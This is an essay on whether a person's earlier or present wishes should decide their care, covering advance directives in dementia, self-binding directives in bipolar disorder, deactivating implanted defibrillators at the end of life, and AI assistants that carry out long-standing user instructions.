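Respect for Alfred's autonomy over his own ear does not explain why his latest decision should prevail, because he made the earlier decision too. A friend who acted on the earlier decision would still be following Alfred's choice, and people do not normally lose their autonomy by sticking to an old resolution. Saying that autonomy favours the latest decision assumes what needs explaining.

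Dougherty also considers dividing a life into person-stages, each with its own moral status. Last week's Alfred could then not consent for today's Alfred, just as a neighbour could not. But this would rule out too much. Nobody could agree to a tattoo, because later stages would have to wear it without having consented, and nobody could make a promise that bound them the following week. These objections also count against the claim that a directive lapses because its author was a different person. But dementia is a much greater psychological change than a loss of nerve, and someone could hold that it creates a new person even though the passing of an ordinary week does not.

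Dougherty's own explanation depends on which rule would serve people best if everyone followed it. The main alternative to letting people withdraw consent is to make it as binding as a promise. Being able to withdraw consent gives people flexibility, which is useful because they tend to learn more over time and often come to see their earlier values as mistaken. This benefit is smaller than it first appears, because people could still make binding consent conditional on wanting the act when the time came. And under the flexible rule, people can make it harder for themselves to back out, for example by promising to mow an enemy's lawn for a year if they do.

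People will sometimes forget these precautions, and Dougherty thinks some of the resulting mistakes are worse than others. A patient who backs out from fear may miss a useful operation. But a man who has irrevocably allowed his boyfriend to enter his home at any time cannot keep him out after they become bitter enemies. Dougherty considers this difference a reason to favour flexibility, though not a decisive one.

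Ease of use matters more to the argument. Someone about to touch another person is usually with them and can ask. The answer settles whether the person consents, because people are the final authority on what they mean now. Past consent depends on memory, and it is too late to ask what the person meant at the time. A rule based on past consent would also be hard to enforce, since an attacker could claim to have taken some earlier remark as unconditional consent.

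In advanced dementia these advantages are much weaker. The doctor can ask, but the patient may change their answer within the hour or not understand the question. As Dougherty points out about contracts, a signed document also avoids most problems of memory. But the Dutch document was ambiguous even though it was written down, and the woman who wrote it could no longer clarify it. Dougherty also describes the ethics of consent as risk-averse, in that people care more about preventing unwanted intrusions than about securing wanted ones. This gives some support to the review committee, which would have let doubt count against a lethal injection. The burden of that caution would have fallen on the woman, who was by most accounts in great distress.

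Philosophers disagree about what "well-formed" means. Andy Egan imagined Subtle Sirens, whose song leaves listeners calm and rational but makes them want to spend their lives listening to it. Odysseus wants to get home to his wife and son, so he tells his sailors beforehand not to untie him. Dougherty thinks they must release him when he asks, because otherwise they would be holding a rational man against his will. At a philosophy conference in 2013, the audience voted 27 to 10 that the sailors could keep him tied up.

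A show of hands proves little, but the majority view has some appeal because the song gave Odysseus no reason to abandon his family. Its defenders must explain which influences disqualify a new preference. Falling in love or moving to a new city can also change what people want without giving them an argument, and few would let friends hold someone to their old plans because of that. The same difficulty arises for AI assistants when users keep their mental capacity but will later want something else. Dementia gives a further reason to doubt the refusal, since it damages reasoning as well as changing desires.

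### The case for the earlier self, and two replies

Even if a patient's refusal is not well-formed, it does not follow that others should carry out the earlier instruction. The best-known argument for carrying it out is in *Life's Dominion* (1993) by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who distinguished two kinds of interest. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as enjoying a meal or avoiding pain. Critical interests concern whether a life is good by the person's own standards, and might include raising children well, doing worthwhile work or keeping one's independence to the end.

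Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagined that, before her illness, Margo had asked doctors not to treat any other serious disease she developed once she had dementia. He thought respect for her autonomy required them to follow that request. He believed autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own convictions. Margo could no longer do this, so her present wishes lacked the authority of her earlier ones. He also thought her critical interests survived, although she had forgotten them, and that a long decline she would have hated could still make her life as a whole worse. He allowed that there might be other good reasons to treat her, but held that doing so would violate her autonomy.

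In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser doubted that most people care as much about the overall shape of their lives as Dworkin supposed, since many take each day as it comes. She added that people who write directives may know very little about life with dementia. A surgeon has to explain an operation before a patient agrees to it, but someone can sign a directive without any such explanation, and cannot revise it later in the light of experience. For Dresser, Margo's present enjoyment of her life is a reason to protect her, and the state may limit what people can demand for their future selves.

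Agnieszka Jaworska took a middle position in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She agreed with Dworkin that autonomy deserves special respect but thought his standard for it was too demanding. In her view, autonomy requires the ability to value things, but not a grasp of one's life as a whole. Valuing something is more than wanting it. A person who values something thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and may feel proud or ashamed of how they live up to it. Many people in the earlier and middle stages of Alzheimer's disease can still value things, although they need help to act on their values. Jaworska argued that carers should then follow those present values, even when they conflict with earlier ones. Her argument is compatible with Dworkin's view of patients who can no longer value anything.

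Jaworska's test would have changed the inquiry in The Hague. The District Court asked whether the woman could understand euthanasia and her own illness, and once it decided that she could not, it saw no point in asking what she wanted. But her remark that "it has not gotten that bad yet" sounds like a judgement about when life stops being worth living. If she meant it that way, it was more than a passing desire and deserved weight even if she could not have explained her diagnosis. It may instead have been a stock phrase left over from the previous year, when she used to add "but not now". Only a patient conversation with her could have shown which it was, and that is a reason to attempt one even where the law does not require it.

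Asscher and van de Vathorst side with the earlier self. They would go further than Dutch law and follow a euthanasia directive even if the patient were not noticeably suffering. They argue that observers can only guess at the interests of someone with advanced dementia, and cannot rule out that the person would be better off not existing in that state. This is a weak reason to end the life of somebody who seems content, because it is just as hard to rule out that the person is better off alive. They have a better argument against the idea that dementia produces a new person with new values. They cite a view that dementia mostly removes values without replacing them, so there may be no new convictions for the old ones to override.

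Dutch law partly matches Dworkin's position. Advance refusals of medical treatment are binding there even when they may shorten life, so a patient like Margo could refuse treatment for pneumonia in advance. She could not secure euthanasia through an advance request alone, because the law requires unbearable suffering when euthanasia is carried out. An old instruction is easier to accept as a reason to leave someone alone than as a reason to kill them, which fits Dougherty's point about unwanted intrusions.

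### How often treatment preferences change

Dresser's worry about uninformed authors depends partly on how often people's preferences change as they become ill. If preferences rarely changed, an old document would be a good guide even when its author had known little about the illness. Earlier reviews suggested that preferences were fairly stable, but those reviews drew on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart.

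Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients. The studies covered topics such as resuscitation, the preferred place of death, and whether the patient would rather live longer or more comfortably. In ten of them, at least half of the patients changed their answer at least once. Among the 15 studies that the reviewers rated good, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each additional round of questions. Changes in health, mood and understanding of the prognosis seemed to play a part, but age and gender did not.

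These figures probably overstate how many patients changed their minds lastingly. The reviewers counted a patient as unstable after a single change, even if the patient later changed back, and where a study gave several estimates they used the highest. Asking patients more times also gives them more chances to change their answers. But temporary changes matter too, because a doctor has to act on one particular day.

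Most of the studies involved patients with cancer, heart failure or kidney failure who could still say what they wanted. They therefore cannot show what someone with advanced dementia would choose, but they do show that illness often changes the preferences of people who can still reason. This supports Dresser's doubts about people who write directives before experiencing the illness, and it makes regular confirmation more valuable. The Dutch woman reaffirmed her request at check-ups every three months, so by 2016 it was much more current than its original date suggests.

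### Asking for treatment over one's own future objection

People with bipolar disorder face a version of this problem in which they later regain their earlier outlook. During a manic episode someone may refuse treatment, spend their savings and ruin a marriage, then recover and wish that somebody had stepped in. A self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, tells clinicians to treat the person in a future crisis even if they object. The person writing it has often been through several episodes, and so knows much more about what to expect than most people writing a directive for dementia.

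Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed an online survey from late 2017. The charity Bipolar UK sent it to 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder took part. Respondents read that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea, and said whether they agreed. 719 (77%) thought it was definitely or probably a good idea, 120 were neutral and 90 were against.

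The researchers then studied 565 written explanations. Among the 463 from supporters, 411 (89%) said that illness distorts their thinking or decisions. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as lower risk. The 65 opponents most often worried about how to write or apply a directive, for example because it might go out of date. But 26 of them said their thinking during episodes was valid. One enjoyed being manic, felt productive then and did not want to go to hospital for it. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and claimed the right to make bad decisions.

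Support is probably lower among people with the condition as a whole. Only 5.61% of the mailing list completed a questionnaire, counting carers, and the question's wording favoured a yes answer. Most of those who gave reasons were white British women, many with degrees. But many had relevant experience. Of the 565, 62% had been in hospital for their mental health and 34% had been compulsorily detained.

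A survey like this also mostly reaches people when they are well. One supporter admitted holding very different views when last detained. Asking people while they are well whether their well selves should decide cannot settle which self has the better claim. But it does provide the judgement of people who have been both well and ill, which is missing in dementia, and these people mostly do not stand by their refusals afterwards. Dougherty would not let such later approval override a well-formed refusal, but it can still be evidence that the refusal was not well-formed.

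Timing is the main practical difficulty. The directive is most useful early in an episode, before much harm has occurred, but at that stage the person may still have the capacity to refuse. Treating them then could mean overriding a competent refusal. Most of the survey's respondents seemed to avoid the problem by assuming that thinking shifts clearly from sound to distorted and that the directive applies only after the shift. Some disagreed, including one who had sometimes been unwell but still perfectly able to decide.

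The Netherlands has had legislation on self-binding directives since 2008 and replaced the original law in 2020. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) sets out the present rules. Someone must assess a person's capacity when that person makes the directive. The directive must specify the treatment, how long it may last, the signs that should trigger it and how long the directive is valid. Before compulsory treatment starts, a second, independent psychiatrist must review the case and a judge must approve it. Someone else therefore makes a new decision when the person is in crisis, whereas a spring gun or a standing payment order acts without one.

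Few people have used the law. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023), van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed seven patients with such directives, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Patients valued having a say in their future care, and one said that without her directive nobody could admit her in time, because she never became dangerous enough to meet the ordinary legal test. Some participants thought a directive could prevent compulsory treatment by reminding patients what they had wanted when well. The researchers found most of the patients through their clinicians, so people with bad experiences may be missing. Interviewees also complained that the procedures were long and complicated. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025) reports that the 2020 law as a whole has been nicknamed a "bureaucratic monster".

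England and Wales have chosen a weaker approach. The Mental Health Act 2025 requires health bodies to tell people at risk of detention about advance choice documents, in which people can record their wishes about care while they have capacity. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) notes that clinicians must consider these documents, but that patients did not gain a statutory right to make them, despite a parliamentary committee's recommendation. According to NHS Providers, clinicians who decide not to follow a document will have to give a reason. These duties did not take effect when the Act became law, and Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources*, an undated guide, lists no start date for them.

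German law gives psychiatric patients more power to refuse treatment than Dutch law does, and makes it much easier for them to change their minds. A valid advance refusal binds psychiatrists even when the patient is in hospital involuntarily and would benefit clinically from treatment. The patient can revoke it without any formality, whereas a Dutch patient who wants to cancel a self-binding directive must meet the same conditions as for making one, including a capacity assessment. Gloeckler and colleagues think the German rule makes sense because a patient who cancels a refusal is only accepting care, while holding them to it could put them in serious danger. The Dutch rule also has a rationale, since a self-binding directive would be useless if patients could cancel it during a manic episode.

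## Implanted defibrillators that shock dying patients

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator is a small device under the skin, with wires running through a vein into the heart. It delivers an electric shock when it detects a potentially fatal heart rhythm. Once the patient has agreed to the operation, nobody has to approve individual shocks. With an advance directive, by contrast, a clinician still has to decide whether to follow it when the time comes.

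*Primary prevention defibrillators in clinical practice* (Sjöblom, 2014) describes how an implanted defibrillator monitors the heart's electrical signals for ventricular tachycardia, in which the main pumping chambers beat too fast, and ventricular fibrillation, in which they quiver and pump almost no blood. Clinicians set the heart rates at which treatment begins, for example around 180 beats a minute for tachycardia and 240 for fibrillation. The device can treat tachycardia with a burst of small pacing pulses, which are painless and restore a normal rhythm about 90% of the time. Otherwise it delivers a shock of 500 to 700 volts, which can be very painful for a patient who is awake.

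Patients usually die years after receiving the defibrillator. The median gap was 7.5 years among 1,724 patients of a hospital in Leiden who died between 2006 and 2023 (Yilmaz and van Erven, 2024, *Half of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator patients remain at risk of painful shocks*).

### Why the shocks become unwelcome

People accept a defibrillator to avoid dying suddenly when they could otherwise live for years. Doctors are not supposed to implant one in someone they expect to die within a year. But most people with the device eventually die of something else, such as heart failure or cancer, and so reach a stage when doctors would no longer offer it to them. By then a shock may only replace a quick death with a slower one, and many patients care more about comfort than extra days.

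Some patients' preferences have changed. Others still want to avoid losing good years, but have none left. The device cannot detect either change because it measures only the heart's rhythm. Sjöblom adds that terminal illness can cause dangerous rhythms, for instance by depriving the body of oxygen or disturbing the balance of salts in the blood. Shocks may therefore become more frequent at a time when patients want them less.

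Cardiologists call a shock "appropriate" if it treats ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation, and "inappropriate" if anything else triggers it. The terms describe whether the device identified the rhythm correctly. A shock can be appropriate in this sense, and covered by the patient's earlier consent, even if the patient would now be horrified by it.

Not everyone's wishes change. Freemantle and Murtagh's review of 22 studies, *Implantable cardioverter defibrillator devices*, describes a survey of 2,403 Swedish patients in which 55% said they would have the battery replaced even if they were seriously ill with a terminal disease. Respondents may be unable to imagine that situation well, as Dresser argued about dementia. Even so, the figure is high enough to rule out switching off the device in every dying patient without asking.

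### How often it happens

Relatives and staff do not notice every shock. Heart Sisters' *Implantable cardiac defibrillator shocks vs. "careful and kind" end-of-life care* (2025) quotes the cardiologist Rachel Lampert, who thinks studies have probably undercounted shocks for this reason. Annika Kinch Westerdahl and colleagues in Sweden avoided the problem by reading the memories of 125 devices that 26 hospitals had removed from patients who died between 2003 and 2010. Sjöblom, who was part of the team, reports that 31 of the 97 patients whose shock function was still on received at least one shock in their last 24 hours, and about a third of those 31 received more than ten. Of the patients who received shocks, 39% showed signs of pain or stress. Only four had inappropriate shocks, so the devices were mostly working as designed.

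More than half of the 125 patients had a do-not-resuscitate order, which tells staff not to try to restart the heart. About two-thirds of these patients still had the shock function on, and ten received shocks, including one who had 42 in the last hour of life. Staff could read the order in the medical records and follow it, but it had no effect on the device. The order does not prove that all these patients wanted the shocks off, since someone might refuse chest compressions and still want to keep the defibrillator, but it should have prompted somebody to ask whether they did.

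These figures are probably too high for patients today. Most of the Swedish patients (82%) had received the device after surviving a dangerous rhythm, so they were more likely to have another. Doctors now often implant it in people who are at risk but have never had such a rhythm.

Most of the other studies are even older. Stoevelaar, Brinkman-Stoppelenburg and colleagues (2018), in *The incidence and impact of implantable cardioverter defibrillator shocks*, reviewed 15 of them, with 1,362 participants. The most relevant results are for patients who did not die suddenly, because a shock during a sudden collapse is usually why the patient wanted the device. Two American studies from the 1990s found that 24% and 33% of these patients received shocks in their last 24 hours, and 14% and 7% in their last hour. In studies that did not separate the causes of death, 3% to 32% of patients received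 shocks in their last 24 hours.

Stoevelaar and colleagues also looked at distress, but the evidence is thin and comes from onlookers. In a survey of Oregon hospices, administrators reported that shocks had distressed 74% of the patients who received them and 92% of the relatives. One nurse had to wrap her body around a patient to stop the flailing.

Switching off the defibrillator's shock function prevents shocks if somebody does it in time. Sherazi, McNitt and colleagues (2013), in *End-of-life care in patients with implantable cardioverter defibrillators*, examined the records of 98 patients who died during MADIT-II, a trial of defibrillators in people with weak hearts after a heart attack.

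| Patients | Number | Shocks in last 24 hours | Shocks in last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock function switched off before death | 15 | 0 | 3 (20%) |
| Left on, in hospice or with a do-not-resuscitate order | 36 | 1 (3%) | 2 (6%) |
| Left on, neither of these | 47 | 9 (19%) | 6 (13%) |

The zero in the first row is unsurprising, because a device cannot deliver shocks when that function is off. Eleven of the 15 patients in that group had the function switched off only in the last week, and three of the 15 received shocks that week, perhaps before anyone switched it off. The comparison is weak evidence about the other two groups, because patients were not assigned to them at random and the last group probably included more people who died without warning.

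Newer studies give mixed results. A Dutch study summarised in *Implantable cardioverter defibrillators at the end of life* (2020) found that 9% of patients received shocks in their last month, compared with 17% to 32% in the older American studies. But Nakazawa, Suzuki and colleagues (2021), in *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator in Japanese patients with end-stage heart failure*, found that 14 of 51 patients (27%) received shocks in their last month. All 51 had advanced heart failure, which probably makes dangerous rhythms more common.

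Any decline may be due as much to better device settings as to better conversations. Clinicians can now program a device to wait longer before treating, which gives a rhythm time to correct itself, and to treat only the most severe rhythms. These settings reduced unnecessary shocks in large trials, but *Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming* notes that researchers did not know how many ordinary patients had devices set this way.

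### A choice that nobody mentions

Patients can revoke their consent at any time. A clinician can painlessly switch off the shocks with a programming device, without affecting the pacemaker function, and can switch them on again later. In an emergency, a magnet taped to the skin over the device suspends the shocks. Switching off the shocks does not in itself cause death. *Multidisciplinary Approach to Ventricular Arrhythmias in the CICU* (2026) treats it as withdrawing treatment, not as euthanasia, so the patient need not meet any of the conditions that applied to the woman in The Hague.

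Many patients, however, do not know that they could consider having the shocks switched off at the end of life. *Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life* (al Jaff, Egorova and colleagues, 2026) cites a European study in which only 25% of patients knew this when their device was implanted. Patients also tend to wait for their doctors to raise the subject. Freemantle and Murtagh describe a survey in which patients trusted clinicians so much that, if nobody mentioned end-of-life choices, they assumed these were unimportant.

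Clinicians also have reasons for not raising deactivation. Gerstenfeld explains in *Are Implanted Defibrillator Therapies Deactivated at End of Life?* that the specialist who implants the device often has no part in the patient's care at the end, while the family doctor may not know that the patient has one. In a nationwide survey of American hospices published in 2010, only 20% had a question about defibrillators on their admission forms, and 10% had a policy of discussing deactivation with patients and families, according to Mount Sinai's *Hospices Not Deactivating Defibrillators in Patients, Patients Receiving Shocks*.

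Advance directives often leave out the defibrillator. Freemantle and Murtagh report a study of patients who had a heart device switched off. Although 57% of them had written a directive, only one directive mentioned the defibrillator. That patient signed it four months after the operation and died ten years later, two days after a clinician turned off the shocks.

The rule that a present refusal defeats earlier consent gives these patients little protection. A defibrillator delivers its shock without anyone asking the patient, so a patient who doesn't know they can refuse has no occasion to do so. Nobody strictly breaks the rule, because the patient hasn't refused. But Dougherty defended the rule partly because whoever is about to act can usually ask first. When a device acts, a person has to ask the patient before the shock.

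Patients also need to be asked about switching off the shocks while they can still answer. People close to death may be unconscious or confused, and a relative or doctor must then decide for them. In Leiden, al Jaff and colleagues found that of 671 patients who had their shocks switched off, 221 (33%) had this done on the last day of life. Some may have decided earlier, but others probably had little part in the decision.

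It is hard to say who is to blame when nobody asks whether a dying patient wants the defibrillator turned off. Suppose a patient with a do-not-resuscitate order receives dozens of shocks. The specialist obtained consent years ago, the device worked correctly, and the ward staff followed the order. This resembles a responsibility gap, but a hospital can prevent such a gap by giving someone the job of asking. If this hospital did so, that person is open to blame for not asking. If it did not, the people who run the hospital seem more at fault than the nurse at the bedside, at least once they had learned of the problem from guidelines.

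### Putting the question on the calendar

In 2010 the main European and American associations of heart rhythm specialists published recommendations for patients nearing the end of life. A survey that year suggested only 4% of European centres discussed deactivation before implanting the device. The Dutch guideline of 2013 proposes raising the subject before implantation, at follow-up when the patient's health changes or the battery needs replacing, and when the patient enters the palliative and terminal phases. In England, NICE's *Chronic heart failure in adults* (2025) tells clinicians to explain before the operation that patients can have the shocks switched off and on again, and when a doctor might offer this. It also calls for a review of stable heart failure patients at least every six months.

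Guidance is less settled on who should discuss deactivation with the patient. The British Heart Foundation favours a heart failure nurse who knows the patient. In one survey, where clinicians could evidently choose more than one answer, 97% chose a cardiologist and 82% a specialist nurse. NICE asks the primary care team to lead the full review of a patient's heart failure care, even while specialists are also involved. Freemantle and Murtagh found no consensus across the 22 studies they reviewed. When several people could reasonably start the conversation, each may assume another already has.

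Patients also disagree about when to discuss turning the defibrillator off. In one study that Freemantle and Murtagh review, 52% wanted to discuss it before implantation and 22% only once they were terminally ill. Others found it strange to talk about turning off a machine that was supposed to save them. In the large Swedish survey, 40% never wanted a conversation about end-of-life care. A clinician can respect that wish and still briefly mention that the choice exists, so the patient knows they can ask about it later.

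The records from Leiden show why regular appointments are not enough. Throughout the study, staff checked each device every six months and a cardiologist saw each patient at least once a year. Yet only 7% of the patients who died in 2006 had had the shock function switched off. The technicians were checking the device, and staff did not necessarily ask patients at these appointments whether they still wanted it.

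By 2022 the share had risen to 59%. Al Jaff and colleagues report a 10% increase in the year after the 2010 recommendations and a further 11% associated with the Dutch guideline in 2013. They cannot show that the guidelines caused the rise, but the timing fits. The share did not increase significantly from 2015 to 2022. In Sweden, too, the improvement was uneven, appearing among patients who died on cardiology wards but not among those under other specialties.

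Over the whole period, 935 of the 1,606 patients in the Leiden study died with the shock function on. The claim that about half of patients remain at risk of a shock is based on this figure, but the study did not count shocks. Leaving the device active was not always a failure, since 139 of these patients died suddenly and may well have wanted it to act. The cause of death was unknown for another 150. The other 646 died of causes such as heart failure, infection and cancer, and many of them could have been asked whether they wanted the shocks switched off. Heart failure is especially difficult because patients often recover from a crisis, so doctors struggle to tell which one will be the last. Only 45% of those who died of it had their shocks switched off, compared with 59% of those who died of cancer.

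It is therefore still unclear whether scheduled review has reduced shocks. The best test of prompting clinicians is a trial reported in *Improving communication in heart failure patient care* (Goldstein, Mather and colleagues, 2019), which included 525 patients with advanced heart failure and a defibrillator at six American centres. Clinicians at some of the centres received training and automatic reminders to discuss switching off the shocks. Conversations about the goals of care were more common with this prompting than in the control group (47% compared with 38%), but discussions about the device did not increase across the whole sample. Clinicians can easily dismiss a reminder when the patient seems likely to live for some time.

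A stricter system would let the authorisation expire unless the patient renewed it at each review. Nobody would have to start an awkward conversation, but a patient who wanted the device could die because they missed an appointment. Unwanted shocks are terrible, but an unwanted death is worse and irreversible. It seems better to leave the device on by default and make a named person responsible for asking whether the patient still wants it on.

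Patients already renew their authorisation, in a way, about every six to eight years, when the battery runs down and they have to agree to another operation to replace the device. In Leiden, 173 patients, or 11%, had a replacement in the last year of their lives. Al Jaff and colleagues suggest talking to patients roughly a year before a replacement is due, when they can still decide whether they want a new device.

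## AI assistants whose users will come to want something else

In *Reasons and persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse consent if he ever asks for it. The article *Parfit and the Russians* discusses what this case means for promises.

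The young man tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and regard her husband as "his corrupted later self". In Futility Closet's retelling, *Persons and Promises* (2016), his ideals fade. When he inherits, he asks her to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise. She thinks that the man she made the promise to no longer exists, and that nobody can therefore release her from it.

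Her reasoning has some support in Parfit's earlier work. In *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973), he held that a person's identity over time consists in psychological connections that vary in strength, and that past commitments bind less when those connections are weak. But this also counts against the young man, because if the landowner is a different person, the young socialist gave away an inheritance that would have belonged to someone else.

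An AI assistant could do the work of both the document and the wife. If a 25-year-old tells an assistant to send 400 euros to an animal charity every December and to refuse any later request to stop, the assistant both makes the payments and holds the donor to the instruction. Unlike a defibrillator, which has little effect on whether a dying patient still wants shocks, an assistant that talks with the donor every day may be the reason the donor stops caring about animals.

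### Whose values should decide

The standard theory of rational choice does not help much here. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) gives the value of an act A as V(A) = Σ p(S) U(AS). The person multiplies the probability of each possible state of the world, S, by the utility of doing A in that state, adds up the results, and chooses the act with the highest total. The formula's single utility function, U, represents one set of values, but the Russian has two sets that favour opposite acts.

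The assistant could follow the values that the donor held when giving the instruction. This lets people make long-term commitments and protect them from temptation, and it resembles Dworkin's view of dementia. But Dworkin's patient could no longer form convictions about her life. The donor at 45 may reason as well as before, with twenty more years of experience, so it is hard to see why the values held at 25 should take precedence just because they came first.

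If the assistant instead follows the donor's values at the time of each payment, the person who bears the cost decides. Dougherty's rule that a present refusal defeats earlier consent also supports this approach. But the assistant would then have to follow every change in the donor's values, whatever caused it. A company that wanted the donor's money could spend a year talking them out of the charity and then truthfully report that it was following their wishes. The Russian would also have no way to protect his ideals, even though he correctly foresaw that wealth would corrupt them.

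A more cautious assistant would act only if both the earlier and the later values favoured the act. This rule favours whatever happens when nobody acts, so it is less neutral than it looks. If the Russian keeps his land unless both his earlier and later selves agree to give it away, the self who wants to keep it always gets his way.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew explains that he spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, and then wrote a book about making choices when one's values may change. He argues that in such choices he should treat himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. A University of Bristol summary of his project says the overall values should be a weighted average of the values held at different times, much as someone might combine several climate scientists' estimates of future sea level.

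In the Russian's case, suppose keeping the land is worth 0 to both selves, and giving it away is worth 100 to the young man and −60 to the older one. If w is the weight on the young man's values, giving the land away scores 100w − 60(1 − w), which is positive when w is above 0.375. With equal weights, the peasants get the land. But if each year of life has the same weight, and he spends five years as a socialist and forty as a contented landowner, w is about 0.11 and he keeps the land.

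The weights therefore decide the outcome, and using either self's values to choose them would beg the question. The sum also requires a common scale for the two men's feelings. An assistant adds a further difficulty, because it could tip the sum towards the user's later values by making them more intense.

### Choices that change the chooser

The Russian's values would probably have changed whatever he signed, but sometimes the choice itself produces the new values. The philosopher Krister Bykvist considers someone who knows that they will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and being married if they stay single. Following their later values doesn't help them choose, because they will prefer whichever option they didn't take.

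Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, argues that people should compare possible lives by how they would feel about each while leading it, not by how they would feel about it while leading a different one. Suppose someone would rate married life at 6 out of 10 while married, and single life at 4 while single. On this view, marriage is the prudent choice, even if the person, once married, would rate single life at 8.

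This gives a clear answer, but it seems to reward lowering someone's standards. If an assistant turned an ambitious student into someone delighted by an evening of short videos, the student might be happier with that life while living it than they would have been with a demanding career. Bykvist is concerned with prudence, not with what others may do to a person, so he could still object to the assistant's method. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, he also warns of incoherence in the foundations if people's preferences determine what is better for them while their desires determine what is good for them.

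L. A. Paul, another philosopher, doubts that people can make the comparison in advance. Someone who has never had a child may be unable to know what being a parent is like, and becoming one may change what they care about. If so, they cannot find the utilities for the formula by imagining the outcome. One reply is that they can treat their future values as uncertain and estimate them from what parents report. That would let them calculate an average, but they would still have to decide whether values they do not yet hold should count.

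Paul's work also raises a problem with relying on approval after the event. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that governments may "nudge" people towards a choice if the choice leaves them better off by their own judgement. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses Paul and Sunstein's concern that if a nudge leads someone into an experience that changes their values, they may approve of the nudge only because their values have changed. Similarly, a donor's gratitude to an assistant for ending the payments would not show that the assistant had done right.

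### How well people foresee their own change

If people could predict how their values would change, they could write instructions that allowed for it. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied how well people predict such changes in more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68. They asked some participants how much they would change over the next ten years and others how much they had changed over the last ten. At every age, people predicted less change in their personality, values and preferences than people ten years older reported. For example, 30-year-olds expected to change less by 40 than 40-year-olds said they had changed since 30.

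One of the studies, with 7,130 participants, asked about things people remember easily, such as their favourite food and the name of their best friend. Another asked 170 people how much they would pay for a concert. Those who named their current favourite band would pay $129 on average to see it in ten years' time, while those who named their favourite band from ten years earlier would pay only $80 to see it in the coming week.

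The main objection is that the study relied on people's memories of how they had changed instead of measuring the change. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, wanted the researchers to ask people for predictions and then check how much they changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had a partial answer. In a separate American survey, 3,808 adults had taken a personality test twice, roughly ten years apart. The correlation between their two results was 0.52, almost the same as the 0.51 between current and remembered personality in the new study. The correlation between current and predicted personality was 0.65, which indicates that people predicted less change than they remembered. But the two studies used different tests, and about 80% of the new study's participants were women recruited through a television show's website.

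The predictions are also hard to interpret because someone who is equally likely to become more or less generous should predict "no change", even if they expect to change a good deal. The researchers tried to avoid this problem by asking 1,163 people how much they would "change as a person". People again predicted less change than others reported, but the question is so vague that their answers are hard to check.

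Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, studied 2,390 Americans who rated their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating ten years later. They compared the predictions with the same people's ratings about nine years later. Ignoring whether ratings rose or fell, they found that 38% of people had predicted the amount of change correctly, 26% had expected too much and 36% too little. They concluded that the illusion did not apply to most people.

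*Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) used the same survey and reached the opposite conclusion. Average satisfaction had barely moved, but only because some people's rises cancelled out other people's falls. A reply, *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020), confirmed that individual ratings had moved by 0.97 points on average, against a predicted 0.82. Busseri and Harris still thought the direction of change mattered, since younger people expected too much improvement and the oldest too much decline.

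The size of individual changes is the better measure for an assistant, because one user's new enthusiasm for a charity does not make up for another user's lost interest. But a gap of 0.15 points is small, and some of it may be noise, since people can give slightly different ratings on different days without having changed. Life satisfaction also differs from the values behind an instruction.

In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and outgoing but expected no further change. This may have been a sensible forecast, since openness tends to level off after adolescence. People can also misremember how they have changed. In *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences*, participants came to care more about a partner's status and resources over 13 years, but believed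 they had come to care less. The Psychologist reports that Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura studied about 5,000 Japanese and American adults and found that the illusion differed between the two cultures.

In the most recent study, *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime for people in general. Participants thought personality changed less than almost anything else on the list. In records of 166,971 people in four countries, however, it changed about as much as life satisfaction, health and income, and often more. Together, these studies give an assistant reason to doubt a user who says "I will always want this", but they do not show how much to discount the prediction.

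The evidence about short-term changes, such as hunger, is firmer. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that people know which way their tastes will move but underestimate how far. In their model, a person's prediction is (1 − α) × utility under future tastes + α × utility under current tastes. If α is 0, the person predicts perfectly, and if it is 1, they expect no change.

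Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. Some chose when hungry and others just after lunch, and the snack was due at a time of day when they would be either hungry or full.

| When choosing | Chose an unhealthy snack for a hungry time | Chose an unhealthy snack for a full time |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

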